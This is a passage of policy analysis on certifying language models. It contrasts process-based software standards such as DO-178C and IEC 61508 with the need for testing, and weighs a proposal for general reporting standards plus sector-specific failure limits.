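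Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so its failure rate can rarely be calculated the way a valve's can. Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, sets no failure rate for software. It requires reviews, tests and records, which become stricter as the consequences of a failure become more serious. IEC 61508 similarly prescribes software development methods for each safety integrity level. Numerical failure-rate targets apply to a whole function of an aircraft or plant, and for the software inside it, regulators rely mostly on evidence about how the software was developed.

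This makes the European emphasis on procedures seem more justified. But process evidence is weaker for language models than for conventional software, whose code engineers can inspect, so a certificate for a language model has to depend more on testing.

### Is it too early for a common standard?

Bisconti and Galisai argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) that standards are necessary now, even though the science is immature. Without them, each provider has to devise its own way to show that its system is adequate, and assessors have to judge evidence in a different form every time. A hospital comparing two assistants might get an average score from one supplier and a list of repaired failures from the other, and it could not tell from these which assistant is better on rare diseases.

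They do not think a general standard can set failure limits for every sector, since a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose two layers, with general standards defining methods and the form of evidence, including confidence intervals for safety-related metrics, variation between runs, and a list of functions the provider has not tested. *Sector profiles* would add the limits. A clinical profile might require a minimum detection rate at stated levels of disease prevalence, while a railway profile could use the same tests with different limits.

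The case for waiting is strongest where a standard would have to define rare cases, because researchers still disagree about what counts as rare. Bisconti and Galisai themselves point out that small changes in the data can greatly reduce performance, and that independent laboratories must be able to run a test and get similar results. If a standard accepted uncorrected verdicts from automated judges and the Commission then cited it, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity from an unreliable test.

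A standard could also entrench a poor method, or large companies could capture it, as Grill warned. Companies might treat a public limit of 4% as a target, even in a stratum where they could achieve 1% or where a single mistake could kill someone.

These objections apply mainly to universal limits, universal definitions of rarity and approved judges, and are much weaker against a standard form for reporting results. The method for calculating an exact confidence interval is settled, and a standard could already require a provider to report the items in the specimen certificate and disclose every attempt. Committees for each sector could then debate limits using comparable results. A hospital can put the same requirements in its contract with the supplier without waiting for a committee.
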